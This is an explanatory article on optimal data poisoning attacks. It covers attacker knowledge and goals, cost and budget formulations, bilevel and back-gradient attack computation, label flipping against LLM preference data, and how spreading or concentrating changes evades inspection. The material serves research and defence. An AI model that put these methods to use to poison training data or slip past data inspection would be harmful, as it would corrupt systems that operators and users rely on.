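# Optimal data poisoning attacks: how attackers trade damage against perturbation budget over time

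## Learners, training data and attackers

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or changes training examples before a machine-learning system learns from them, so that the resulting model serves the attacker's ends. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, noted that someone who cannot access the code inside a car or a robot may still be able to supply the data it learns from. A small share of the data can be easy to control. Carlini and colleagues, whose result *SAGE* (2026) cites, showed that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, by buying expired web domains. The attacker in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) weighs effort, chance of detection and success together, since an operator who notices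 the attack may discard the whole training set. Researchers who study optimal attacks ask how an attacker can achieve the most with a limited amount of tampering.

An email provider might let users mark messages as spam or legitimate, then retrain its spam filter on the marked messages. A spammer could open accounts and mark messages too. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) includes classifiers retrained on data collected during use among those vulnerable to poisoning. Similar incidents have happened outside the laboratory. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, reports that Microsoft's chatbot Tay picked up offensive statements from its users and that a group of extremists submitted mislabelled pictures to distort Google's image search.

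### How a learner turns data into a model

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as θ. In a simple spam filter, the input x lists how often each of a few thousand words occurs in a message, and θ holds one weight per word. The filter multiplies each count by its weight, adds the results, and classes the message as spam if the total is positive. Training chooses θ so that the filter's outputs agree with the labels y in the training data. A loss function measures the disagreement on one item, for example as half the squared difference between output and label. "Learner" covers both the training algorithm under attack and the model it produces.

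Most modern learners arrive at their parameters in many small steps, by stochastic gradient descent. At each step the algorithm takes a batch, a small group of training items, and averages their losses into a single quantity L. It then computes the gradient ∇L, the direction in which a change of the parameters would raise L fastest, and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

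θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. The batch may contain a single item, as in the example learner in Zhu's *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018).

An example with invented numbers shows what the attacker gains from this rule. Suppose the filter has one weight, w, for the word "refund", that spam is labelled +1 and legitimate mail −1, and that every message in the example contains the word once. The filter's output is then w, the loss is ½(w − y)², and the gradient is w − y. Let w be 0.8 and η be 0.1. A correctly labelled spam message moves the weight from 0.8 to 0.82. With a false label, the same message moves it from 0.8 to 0.62, nine times as far in the opposite direction, because the gap between output and label is 1.8 rather than 0.2. Six correctly labelled spam messages in a row then bring the weight back to 0.798. A false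 label therefore moves the weight furthest when the learner is nearly right, but later clean data gradually reverse the effect. If the filter instead learns from batches of ten spam messages, one false label per batch exactly cancels the effect of the nine correct ones, so the weight stays at 0.8 while the attack continues, whereas without the attack it would climb toward 1.

Learners usually minimise the loss plus a regularisation penalty on large parameters, which helps keep the model from fitting noise in its training data. The penalty is commonly (κ/2)‖θ‖², half the sum of the squared parameters times a regularisation strength κ. For a linear model with squared loss, minimising loss plus penalty over a whole dataset is ridge regression. In gradient descent the same penalty takes the form of weight decay, where each step multiplies the parameters by 1 − ηκ, a number slightly below one,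 before making the usual correction. In the one-weight filter with clean labels and κ = 0.5, both methods give a weight of 1/(1 + κ), about 0.67. Some learners pull the parameters towards an earlier model instead of towards zero. The notation for the regularisation constant varies, even within Mei and Zhu's work, which uses λ, μ or C depending on the learner, and a large C means weak regularisation. This constant is part of the learner and is separate from the attacker's costs.

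### Fixed datasets and streams

A learner with a fixed dataset has all its items before training begins, and looks for the parameters that minimise the loss over all of them. The order of the items does not affect that minimum. The attacker acts once, before training. When data arrives as a stream, the learner updates its parameters with each new item or batch. The email provider could gather a month of user reports and retrain the filter from scratch, or it could adjust the filter every few minutes.

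Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, identified two ways that streaming changes the attacker's problem. An altered item affects every later state of the model, so its effect is harder to compute than when the training data is fixed. An item's position in the stream also matters, and tampering at some positions may be far more effective than at others. Wang and Chaudhuri also distinguished two settings. In the "semi-online" setting, the operator trains on a stream but uses only the final model, so the attacker cares only about that model. In the "fully-online" setting, the operator uses the model while it learns, as with a tool that predicts stock prices, and the attacker gains at every step.

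Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, observed that an attacker on a data stream can watch how the model responds to earlier tampering and adapt, which makes streaming attacks potentially more dangerous than attacks on a fixed dataset. They also thought that streams of user-generated data, as in online shopping, are comparatively easy to tamper with. However, an attacker on a live stream has to act before the rest of the data has arrived.

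Neural networks blur the distinction between learning from a fixed dataset and learning from a stream. They usually train on a fixed dataset in batches, so their parameters change repeatedly, as they would on a stream, and the order of the data has some influence. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) treats this case by fixing the order of the items and assuming the attacker knows the parameters at every iteration. The attacker can therefore change plan during training, even though the dataset never grows.

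Data poisoning differs from an evasion attack, in which the attacker leaves a finished model as it is and changes the input. Zhu states the evasion task as finding the smallest change to an item that makes the model classify it differently. For example, a spammer evades a filter by misspelling "refund" to get one message through. The same spammer could poison the filter by filing false reports until it no longer treats the word as a sign of spam, which helps every later message that uses the word until the provider retrains on cleaner data. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, also separates attacks at the training stage from attacks at the deployment stage. It treats direct tampering with the parameters as a separate attack, called model poisoning, which needs a different kind of access.

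### What the attacker can do

An attacker may add items, alter existing ones or relabel them, and Zhu also allows deletion. Which of these is realistic depends on the system. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) assumes that an attacker can rarely edit a stored training database but can often add new data to it, for instance by leaving malware samples where a security firm collects them. The spammer with a few hundred accounts is in that position. When data arrives as a stream, papers more often assume that the attacker intercepts it. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the attacker catches each item on its way to the learner and passes on a modified version.

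A label-flip attack changes an item's label and leaves its content intact, while a clean-label attack makes small changes to the content and keeps the correct label. *SAGE* calls clean-label attacks the stealthier kind, because each item passes an inspection that would immediately expose a flipped label. Label attacks require less computation, however, which is why Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023) chose them in *Attacks on Online Learners*. A label is a single number, whereas an image has thousands, and an attacker on a data stream has little time to calculate.

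### What the attacker can know

Planning an attack depends on what the attacker knows about the learner's update rule, its current parameters, the data so far, and the data still to come. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, a black-box attacker has almost none, and a grey-box attacker is anywhere in between. The spammer would be a grey-box attacker, because he knows his own reports, can send test messages to his own mailbox to see where they land, and may guess the type of model, but does not see other users' reports.

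Most of the theory starts from much stronger assumptions. Biggio and colleagues gave their attacker the entire training set and conceded that this is generally unrealistic. Mei and Zhu likewise called full knowledge of the learning algorithm a strong assumption and a starting point. One defence of these assumptions is that they yield a worst case, and an operator who can withstand it need not guess what the attacker knows. The other is that attackers can often work around missing knowledge by collecting similar data, training a substitute model on it, computing the attack against the substitute and using it on the real learner. Cinà and colleagues report that most black-box poisoning attacks to date work this way.

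Knowledge of future data is harder to justify as an assumption, and the papers differ on how much of it the attacker has. Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker knows the whole stream in advance, including its order, in both the semi-online and fully-online cases. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) uses the same two terms, but its fully-online attacker knows the stream only up to the present step and can insert items only at positions fixed beforehand. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the update rule, the initial model and the past data, but neither the future items nor the distribution that generates them. They use "clairvoyant" for an attacker who does know the future items. Nobody expects such an attacker in practice, but Margiotta and colleagues use the clairvoyant attack as an upper bound on what any real attacker could achieve on the same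 stream.

### What the attacker wants

The first possible aim is a target model, a particular set of parameters that the attacker wants the learner to reach. In Mei and Zhu's example, a hypothetical attacker wants a spam filter that ignores the word "credit". To find such a filter's weights, they copied the training data, set the frequency of "credit" to zero in every message, and trained on the copy. The resulting weights gave the word no influence and were otherwise close to the original weights. The attacker then tries to steer the real learner toward these weights.

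Another aim is general degradation, where the attacker wants the model to make as many mistakes as possible for everybody, as a competitor of the email provider might. This aim can often be expressed as a target model too. In Margiotta and colleagues' study of label flipping, the target is the model that gives the opposite of the correct answer on every input. A target is mathematically convenient because an analyst can track the current model's distance from it as a single number throughout training.

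A backdoor makes a model give an answer the attacker chose whenever an input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase at the foot of an email. The model otherwise behaves normally. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require the attacker to control both training data and test data, so they are both training-time and deployment-time attacks. Cinà and colleagues distinguish them from targeted attacks, which aim to cause errors on particular inputs without altering those inputs. Zhang and colleagues use "backdoor" more loosely, for any attack that aims at unexpected behaviour on special examples, so their term includes some attacks that Cinà and colleagues would call targeted.

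### From spam and worms to data streams

Data poisoning was first studied as a computer security problem. NIST dates the first attacks to 2006, against programs that generate signatures of computer worms, and the first attack on spam classification to 2008. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) credits Barreno and colleagues with introducing the idea, and Cinà and colleagues name them as one of three groups working on it in 2006. These early attacks were rules of thumb for particular systems. In 2012 Biggio and colleagues computed attack points for support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible margin. In their example runs on pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images, adding one image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, though results varied widely between samples this small. Cinà and colleagues credit another 2012 paper, by Xiao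 and colleagues on label flips, with first writing the attack as one optimisation problem nested inside another. Mei and Zhu extended that form to a broad family of learners in 2015, and *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) addressed neural networks. All of this work concerned fixed datasets. An earlier attack on streaming data had targeted a single chosen input, but systematic work began in 2018, when Wang and Chaudhuri treated streaming attacks in general and Zhu proposed control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time, as a foundation for them. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues dropped the assumption that the attacker knows future data, and in 2023 Margiotta and colleagues derived where a simple learner ends up under a sustained attack. Poisoning research now also covers large language models, as *Empirical Evaluation of Data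 Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) records.

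## Damage, cost and budget

A poisoning attacker wants to change the model a lot while changing the data only a little. To calculate the best attack, an analyst has to express both goals as numbers. The attack objective measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants, so the attacker tries to minimize it. The perturbation cost is the penalty the attacker assigns to a change in the data, such as its squared size or the number of altered items.

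Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, wrote down three ways to combine such quantities. In machine teaching, someone who already knows which model the learner should end up with designs the training data to produce it, and poisoning is the case where the teacher is hostile. With C for the weight on the cost, B for a budget and G for a goal, the attacker's problem can take these forms:

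- penalised: minimise attack objective + C × perturbation cost
- capped: minimise the attack objective, with a perturbation cost of at most B
- least-cost: minimise the perturbation cost, with an attack objective of at most G

A spammer who pays for each fake account faces roughly the penalised problem. If he has 200 accounts and can't get more, he faces the capped problem. If he needs one particular message to reach people's inboxes and wants to use as few accounts as possible, he faces the least-cost problem.

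### When the three forms agree

Take an attacker with a single choice, the size a of the perturbation, where 0 leaves the data clean and 1 replaces every clean label by the attacker's target label. Let d be the model's relative distance, which is 0 at the clean solution and 1 at the attacker's target, and suppose for simplicity that d = a. If the attack objective is ½(1 − d)² and the perturbation cost is ½a², the penalised attacker minimises

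½(1 − a)² + ½Ca²

The derivative, −(1 − a) + Ca, is zero at a = 1/(1 + C). With C = 3, the attacker chooses a = 0.25. An attacker with no penalty but a cap of 0.25 on a makes the same choice, because the attack objective keeps falling until a reaches 1. An attacker who wants to lower the attack objective to 0.281, its value at this choice, using the smallest possible a also chooses 0.25.

The three attackers have picked the same point on a trade-off curve, which shows the lowest attack objective achievable at each perturbation cost. Here the attack objective is 0.5 at zero cost and falls to zero at a cost of 0.5. At a = 0.25 the curve's slope is −3, so a small increase in cost lowers the attack objective by three times as much. The penalised attacker stops there because, with C = 3, he accepts extra cost only if it lowers the objective by at least three times as much. Anyone who knows the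 curve can therefore convert a cap into a weight and back. A cap above 1 has no effect in this example and corresponds to C = 0.

A trade-off curve can also level off before the attacker reaches his target. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models* (Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, 2016) studies an attacker who falsifies the past values fed into a forecasting model but leaves the model's parameters unchanged. In its example, each day's forecast is 0.5 times the previous day's value minus 0.6 times the value two days earlier. An attacker who wants forecasts of 1, 10 and 10 for Wednesday, Thursday and Friday cannot get them however much he alters the past values, because a 1 followed by a 10 forces Friday's forecast to be 4.4. Alfeld and colleagues call the gap between the target and the nearest achievable forecast the attacker's "disappointment". The penalised and capped problems still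 have solutions in this case, but a least-cost problem that requires the exact target has none.

### When the three forms disagree

The translation between caps and weights relies on diminishing returns. Suppose instead that the attack succeeds completely at a = 0.5 or above and fails completely below it, and that success is worth 1 to the attacker. With the same cost function, a perturbation of 0.5 has a cost of C/8. He chooses 0.5 if C is below 8 and leaves the data alone if C is above 8. No value of C makes him choose 0.3 or 0.7, although a real attacker could face either as a cap.

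The disagreement matters more when partial success is worth something. Suppose a perturbation of 0.4 brings a gain of 0.2, while 0.5 still brings the full gain of 1. An attacker with a cap of 0.45 will choose 0.4 and gain 0.2. A penalised attacker will never choose 0.4, because the penalty per unit of gain is 0.4C there and only 0.125C at 0.5, so whenever 0.4 is better than not attacking, 0.5 is better still. An analyst who solves the penalised problem for every C will therefore miss an attack that a capped attacker would use.

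*Adversarial Examples for Model-Based Control* (2022) contains a similar case, again with tampering at the input and not in the training data. The damage is a quadratic function of the perturbation, so doubling the perturbation quadruples the damage. If the perturbation's length is capped, the best perturbation uses the whole budget in the direction to which the controller is most sensitive. If the attacker instead faced a penalty proportional to squared length, doubling the perturbation would quadruple the penalty too. The attacker would then do nothing if the penalty rate were above a certain threshold, and would want a perturbation of unlimited size if it were below.

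Damage can also rise in a step in experiments on real learners. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), an attacker flips training labels so that a vehicle classifier mistakes trucks for cars. Trained on clean labels, the classifier almost never made this mistake. With 48 labels flipped, 0.5% of the training set, it mistook 95.7% of trucks for cars. Flipping more labels did not increase the damage: the rate was 94.9% with 96 flipped and 95.7% with 192. The experiment tested nothing between zero and 48 flipped labels, so the smallest number that does this much damage is 48 or fewer, but exactly how many is unknown.

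### Objectives and weights in the control papers

In his 2018 paper on optimal control, Zhu divides the attacker's total cost into a running cost, added at every training step, and a terminal cost, which depends only on the final model. The running cost covers the tampering and might be the number of modified items, the distance by which the attacker moves their features, or 1 per step for an attacker who wants to finish quickly. The terminal cost represents the attack objective, for instance the distance between the final model and a target model.

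Zhu also allows an all-or-nothing objective, which is zero if the learner reaches exactly the target model and infinite otherwise. The target can also be a set of models, such as all those that classify one chosen future item as positive with a given margin. Because no saving on perturbation can offset an infinite penalty, the penalised problem becomes one of reaching the target at the lowest perturbation cost, and C has no influence. In *Adversarial Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, Zhu (2019) combined the infinite penalty with a cost of 1 per step and a limit on the size of every item, so the attacker looks for the shortest sequence of permitted items that brings the learner to the target.

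Zhang and colleagues have an attacker who wants a bad model at every step, so they include the attack objective, which they call the nefarious cost, in the running cost:

running cost = λ × attack objective + perturbation cost

The attacker minimises the expected sum of these costs, with later steps counting for less. The attack objective can be the distance to a target model or the learner's loss on chosen examples. If the attacker only wants to drive the learner away from a good model, it can be the negative of the distance from that model. An attacker with this last objective never finishes, so only the perturbation cost or the limits on the data stop him.

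In this formula λ multiplies the attack objective, so it equals 1/C, and a large λ describes an attacker who will accept large perturbations to do more damage. The size of λ means little without the units of the objective. Zhang and colleagues used λ = 100 against logistic regression, where the objective is the negative cosine similarity between the learner's weights and the target weights. Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, so a complete reversal justifies at most 200 units of squared perturbation per step. Against a clustering learner they used λ = 10, but there the objective is a squared distance, which has no upper limit, so the attacker with the smaller λ may well accept larger perturbations.

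The meaning of λ varies, even among papers with overlapping authors. In Alfeld and colleagues' quadratic-cost example and in Zhu's slides *Machine Teaching* (2015), λ multiplies the attacker's effort, so a large λ means a reluctant attacker. Zhu's 2019 slides put λ on the objective in a streaming example and on the squared perturbation in a forecasting example. In his 2018 paper, λ is the attacker's weight in one equation and the regularisation strength of a support vector machine in another.

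Zhu and colleagues illustrate the effect of the regularisation strength κ with a learner that fits a line through the origin to a single point. If the learner uses no regularisation, the teacher can put the point on the desired line. With ridge regression, the point has to be further out. For a point at x = 1, a desired slope of 1 and κ = 0.5, the label must be 1.5. The learner determines this requirement, regardless of how much weight the attacker gives to keeping the perturbation small. That weight determines whether the attacker uses a label of 1.5 or settles for, say, a label of 1.2 and a slope of 0.8.

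### Many small changes or a few large ones

Suppose an attacker wants to raise the mean of 100 points by 0.1. The values must rise by 10 in total, and the attacker can divide this amount among the points in any way. The cost of each division depends on the measure:

| Cost measure | All 100 points move by 0.1 | Ten points move by 1 | One point moves by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared changes | 1 | 10 | 100 |
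| Sum of absolute changes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Number of changed points | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Largest single change | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

If the budget limits the sum of squared changes, the attacker spreads the shift evenly over as many points as possible. If it limits the number of points changed, the attacker puts the whole shift into a single point. If it limits the sum of absolute changes, it makes no difference to the attacker how the shift is divided among points.

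The attacker is no longer indifferent when some points influence the model more than others. Suppose a unit change to one point moves the model by 2, a unit change to another moves it by 1, and the attacker needs a total movement of 10. If cost is the sum of absolute changes, he minimizes it by concentrating on the most influential point, so he changes that point by 5 and leaves the other alone. If cost is the sum of squared changes, that attack costs 25, and he can get the same effect for 20 by changing the points by 4 and 2, which makes each change proportional to the point's influence.

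*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) reports that the number of rewards an optimal attack alters depends on how the size of the alteration is measured. In a simulated vehicle task, the learner estimates a reward function from 400 recorded steps and then computes a way of driving that maximises the reward. The attacker looks for the smallest alteration to the recorded rewards that makes the vehicle drive to a destination of the attacker's choice. When size was measured by Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares, the optimal attack changed every reward very slightly. When size was measured by the sum of absolute changes, the attack worked just as well and altered only 10 of the 400 rewards. In a maze task, the same switch reduced the attack to raising a single reward by 3.27.

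The choice of measure also affects how the required perturbation grows with the amount of data. Ma and colleagues analysed a learner that averages the rewards recorded for each action in each situation. If every training item appears twice, the attacker has to shift twice as many rewards by the same amount to get the same averages. The sum of absolute changes then doubles, the Euclidean length rises by about 41%, and the largest single change stays the same.

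Binary labels leave the attacker less freedom, because every flip is the same size. Squared, absolute and counted costs therefore rank attacks identically, and the attacker only chooses which labels to flip. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) solves this problem exactly for a strongly regularised support vector machine with two classes. The machine's prediction on a test item is the sign of a sum with one term per training label, and flipping a label reverses the sign of its term. The smallest successful attack flips the labels whose terms most support the current prediction, in descending order, until the sum changes sign. If the terms are 3, 3, 2 and −1, for example, the sum falls from 7 to 1 after one flip and to −5 after two. The attacker needs two flips, which guarantees the operator that an attacker with a budget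 of one label cannot change this prediction.

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, applied the least-cost form to preference labels. Developers use these labels, which record which of two answers a person prefers, to train large language models. A reward model learns from the labels to score answers. It usually has far fewer features than there are labels, so many patterns of flips produce the same reward model, and the attacker can look for the one with the lowest cost. For instance, if two comparisons have identical features, flips in opposite directions cancel out, and the attacker can omit both. Kusaka and colleagues showed that this search is a convex problem, which standard software can solve, and that the solution never costs more than the attack it starts from. Their theory assumes that the attacker can adjust the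 probability of each label continuously, so an attacker who has to flip whole labels may not reach the calculated minimum.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) gives a cruder bound that is easier to calculate. It divides the total shift the attack must cause in the learner's gradient by the largest shift a single flip can cause, which gives a minimum number of flips. If the attacker will accept missing the required shift by some amount, he can subtract that amount before dividing, so the minimum falls linearly as this tolerance grows. The number of flips actually needed may be much higher, because individual flips rarely all push the gradient in the required direction.

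### What the cost stands for

Perturbation cost can represent effort, limited access or the risk of detection, and each suggests a different formula. Alfeld and colleagues matched formulas to particular attackers. An attacker who uses a network of hijacked computers to inflate visits to a website can add only a limited number of false visits each day and cannot remove real ones, so the perturbation is capped at each step. A trader who uses a stock of a commodity to inflate past values has a cap on the total perturbation. A paper mill owner who varies the mill's electricity use to mislead a forecaster incurs electricity costs or loses production, which Alfeld and colleagues approximate with a quadratic penalty.

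Limits on the direction of a change can matter as much as limits on its size. In an experiment with natural gas prices, Alfeld and colleagues gave two attackers the same total budget and only let them raise past values. The attacker who wanted two spikes in the forecast came close to the best achievable result, but the one who wanted two dips failed to produce the first. An attacker without these constraints could have produced both dips.

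*Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods* (2021) justifies a cap on perturbations by saying that attackers can often control only a small fraction of the transmitted data. This reason supports a cap on the number of altered items better than it supports the paper's convex norms, which measure the size of the alteration. *Online Poisoning Attacks Against Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2022) caps the size of the perturbation relative to the size of the data, so the attacker may make larger changes to a stronger signal.

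Researchers disagree about which changes are hardest to detect. *Adversarial Examples for Model-Based Control* limits the total size of the perturbation so that people and automated detectors cannot tell the altered series from the original. Ma and colleagues suggest that an attack on a few items can be harder to detect. Which is harder to detect depends on how the data is inspected. In the example of the 100 points, an inspector who flags any point that moved by more than 3 would catch the single shift of 10 but miss the hundred shifts of 0.1. An inspector who compares five random points with trusted copies would always find the small shifts but would miss the single large one 95% of the time. An operator who checks only overall accuracy may notice neither kind. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, accuracy stayed at 87.6% with 48 flipped labels, because trucks made up only about 3% of the data.

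### Whether costs add up

Zhu points out that the control formulation assumes the attacker's costs add up over the steps. He raises this limitation when discussing attacks on finished models, but his poisoning formulas also sum the costs. Zhang and colleagues sum them too, but discount them by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a perturbation at step 100 counts about 37% as much as the same one at the start.

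The assumption is reasonable for an attacker who pays a bribe for each label, but less so for the spammer, who pays to open an account and can then file more reports from it almost for free. Costs at neighbouring steps may also interact. A paper mill might make up for one lost day of production but not two in a row, so two consecutive idle days would cost more than twice as much as one. Alfeld and colleagues' quadratic cost can represent this because it can include terms that multiply one day's change by another's.

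Adding the detection risks of individual steps overstates the total risk when the steps are independent. If an attacker has a 1% chance of being caught at each step, the chance of being caught within 10 steps is 9.6%, close to the sum of 10%. Over 100 steps, the chance is 63%, while the sum is 100%. An analyst can instead add the logarithms of the chances of escaping detection at each step, which gives the logarithm of the overall chance of escaping. This method fails if the inspector accumulates evidence, because each alteration then makes the next one riskier.

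Control theory's general remedy is to enlarge the state, which is everything the attacker tracks from step to step. If the state includes the number of open accounts or the evidence the inspector has gathered so far, the cost of each step can depend on what the attacker did earlier, and the total cost is again a sum over the steps. The attacker then has a larger problem to solve, because he must track these quantities as well as all the learner's parameters. He also needs to know how the inspector weighs evidence, which the squared distances in Zhang and colleagues' experiments do not represent.

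## Poisoning a fixed dataset in one step

An attacker who poisons a fixed dataset changes the data to influence the model trained on it, so to judge a change he has to work out what model the learner would produce. Testing every option is impractical because there are about 17 trillion ways to flip 10 labels out of 100, and each would need its own training run.

### Two nested optimisations

Let D₀ be the clean dataset, D the poisoned one, and θ̂(D) the parameters the learner reaches when it trains on D. With A for the attack objective and L for the learner's loss, including any regularisation penalty, the penalised attack is

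minimise A(θ̂(D)) + C × cost(D, D₀) over all permitted D,

where θ̂(D) minimises L(D, θ) over θ

This is a bilevel optimisation problem, because the attacker's minimisation contains the learner's. Mei and Zhu noted that bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, so nobody expects a fast algorithm for all of them. They therefore narrowed the problem. Their attacker changes only continuous quantities, such as word frequencies or the target values in a regression. Their learner must have a convex loss, so every local minimum is also a global one.

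### The attacker's gradient

Under these conditions the attacker can calculate how a small change to the data will move the trained model. At the bottom of the bowl the gradient of the learner's loss is zero:

∇L(D, θ̂) = 0

Suppose the attacker changes one number u in the data by a small amount du. If the parameters stayed where they were, the gradient would change by m du, where m is the derivative of ∇L with respect to u. Retraining moves the parameters by dθ̂, which changes the gradient by a further H dθ̂. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. The gradient has to be zero again after retraining, so the two changes must cancel:

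H dθ̂ + m du = 0, and therefore dθ̂/du = −H⁻¹m

If g is the gradient of the attack objective with respect to the parameters, the objective changes with u at the rate −gᵀH⁻¹m. The attacker gets the full gradient by adding C times the derivative of the perturbation cost.

The inverse Hessian appears because m measures only how hard the altered number pushes on the parameters, and how far they move also depends on the curvature of the loss. The less the loss curves, the further the parameters must move to bring the gradient back to zero.

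A line through the origin makes this concrete. Take five points with inputs 1, 1, 1, 1 and 4, and labels equal to the inputs, so that least squares gives a slope of 1. For half the sum of squared errors, the Hessian is the sum of the squared inputs, which is 20. Raising a label by one unit therefore raises the slope by the point's input divided by 20: 0.05 for each of the first four points and 0.2 for the fifth. (A ridge penalty would add κ to the 20 and make every label change less effective.) An attacker who wants to raise the slope by 0.5 could do it in any of these ways:

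| Label changes | Sum of squared changes | Sum of absolute changes |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the input: 0.5 four times, then 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Equal: 1.25 five times | 7.81 | 6.25 |
| Fifth point only: 2.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |

The proportional attack shifts the line with the smallest possible sum of squared label changes. Changing only one label requires a larger sum, and changing all five equally requires the largest of the three. The proportional attack is also hard to detect, because the poisoned labels (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 6) lie exactly on the new line, and an operator who looks for points far from the line will find none. Changing all five labels equally leaves an error of 0.75 at every point, and changing only one leaves an error of 0.5 at every point.

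Mei and Zhu ran both kinds of attack on a regression fitted to the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. The clean data slope downwards by about 0.1 days per year, and the attacker wants to hide this warming trend. With a squared cost, the best attack tilted the whole series until the fitted line was flat. With an absolute cost, it changed only the final year. If the slope is exactly 0.1, the tilt changes no year by more than 5 days, but the single change has to be about 172 days, which anyone who knows the lake would notice.

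### Following the gradient

Mei and Zhu compute an attack by repeatedly moving the data a little way along the attacker's gradient, bringing it back into the permitted set if necessary, and then retraining the learner. For the attacker who wants a spam filter to ignore "credit", the procedure lowered the word's frequency in spam and raised it in legitimate mail. It reached the target weights with an effort of 232, compared with 390 for deleting the word from the data. In a second experiment, the attacker wanted a support vector machine to judge 1,600 wines by their alcohol content alone. The computed attack took an effort of 370, compared with 515 for moving each wine to the nearest place where the target model would classify it comfortably.

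However, a gradient gives only local information. In the five-point example, suppose the attacker changes the fifth point's input, x, instead of its label, which stays at 4. The fitted slope is then (4 + 4x)/(4 + x²). If he wants the lowest possible slope and follows the gradient from x = 4, he keeps increasing x, and the slope approaches zero but never goes below it. He could have reached a slope of −0.62 by moving the point to x = −3.24. The learner's loss is convex throughout, so a convex learner does not guarantee a convex attack problem. Mei and Zhu state that their support vector machine attack is convex, but this is not assured for other gradient attacks.

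The other limit is computation, because the Hessian of a learner with p parameters has p² entries and takes time proportional to p³ to invert. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* attacks an image classifier with about 450,000 parameters, whose Hessian would have roughly 200 billion entries. Attackers usually avoid the inversion by solving Hv = g for v, then computing the effect of any change in the data as −mᵀv. An iterative solver needs only products of H with a vector, and the attacker can estimate each product from the difference between two gradients without computing the full matrix. The derivation still assumes that the learner's gradient is zero, but neural networks usually stop training well before that, and their losses are not convex.

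### Differentiating through the training steps

The 2017 back-gradient paper models training as a fixed number of gradient steps, T, rather than assuming that the learner fully minimises its loss. Each step is a smooth function of the parameters and the data, so the attacker can apply the chain rule through all T steps.

The one-weight filter with a learning rate of 0.1 shows how the two methods relate. If every message contains the word once and has the same label, a small change to that label moves the fully trained weight by the same amount, so the sensitivity is 1. After T steps from a fixed starting weight, the sensitivity is 1 − 0.9ᵀ, which is 0.65 after 10 steps and 0.998 after 60. Differentiating through enough steps therefore gives nearly the same answer as the inverse Hessian. With few steps the answer is smaller, which is correct for a learner that stops there.

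The chain rule runs backwards from the final parameters, so it needs the parameters at every earlier step. Storing them all would take too much memory for a large network. The back-gradient method instead recomputes them by running gradient descent in reverse, adding back what each step subtracted. Its running time is proportional to T, and it doesn't need to invert a matrix. The method requires the learner's updates to be smooth and the attacker to be able to retrace them. According to the paper, gradient descent with a fixed step size meets both conditions.

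The retracing in its pseudocode is approximate, though, because it uses the gradient at the later parameters. For example, with a label of 1, a training step moves a weight from 0.8 to 0.82, but the reverse step takes it back to 0.802 instead of 0.8. These errors can build up over a long run. The experiments used values of T between 60 and 200.

The method optimises one poisoning point at a time, with a label fixed in advance. On a spam dataset with 100 clean training messages, poisoning 15% of the data raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30%, and that of a small neural network to as much as 25%. Poisoning less than 6% of the data nearly doubled the error of a linear classifier of handwritten digits. Although the gradient calculation was also feasible for a larger network, adding ten poisoning points to 1,000 clean images, under 1% of the data, did not significantly raise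 that network's error. The same number of points raised a linear classifier's error from 2% to 4.3%.

### Aiming at a target model

If the attacker knows which parameters he wants, he can avoid differentiating through the learner altogether. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, proposed an attack that adds points one by one:

1. Train the learner on the clean data plus the poisoning points chosen so far.
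2. Find the point on which the current model's loss exceeds the target model's loss by the most.
3. Add that point to the training set and repeat.

The target model fits each new point much better than the current model does, so training on that point moves the learner towards the target. The attacker needs to know the clean data and the training procedure. He can add points with any features and labels but cannot edit existing ones, and he does not have to decide in advance how many to add.

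For convex losses with suitable regularisation, Suya and colleagues proved that the largest loss difference in step 2 shrinks towards zero. After T points it is at most

(R + L(target) − L(clean model)) / (cT)

where both losses are measured on the clean data, c is a constant that depends on the target and the task, and R grows only as fast as log T. The formula favours targets that fit the clean data fairly well. An attacker with a choice between several models that serve his purpose should prefer the one with the lowest loss on that data.

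They also derived a minimum number of points that any attack that only adds data needs to produce the target model. Leaving out the regularisation terms, suppose a rival model's total loss on the clean data is 500 lower than the target's. If each poisoning point can reduce that gap by at most 2, then with fewer than 250 points the rival still has the lower total loss, and the learner will not choose the target. The attacker can repeat this calculation with each intermediate model produced during the attack and keep the highest minimum.

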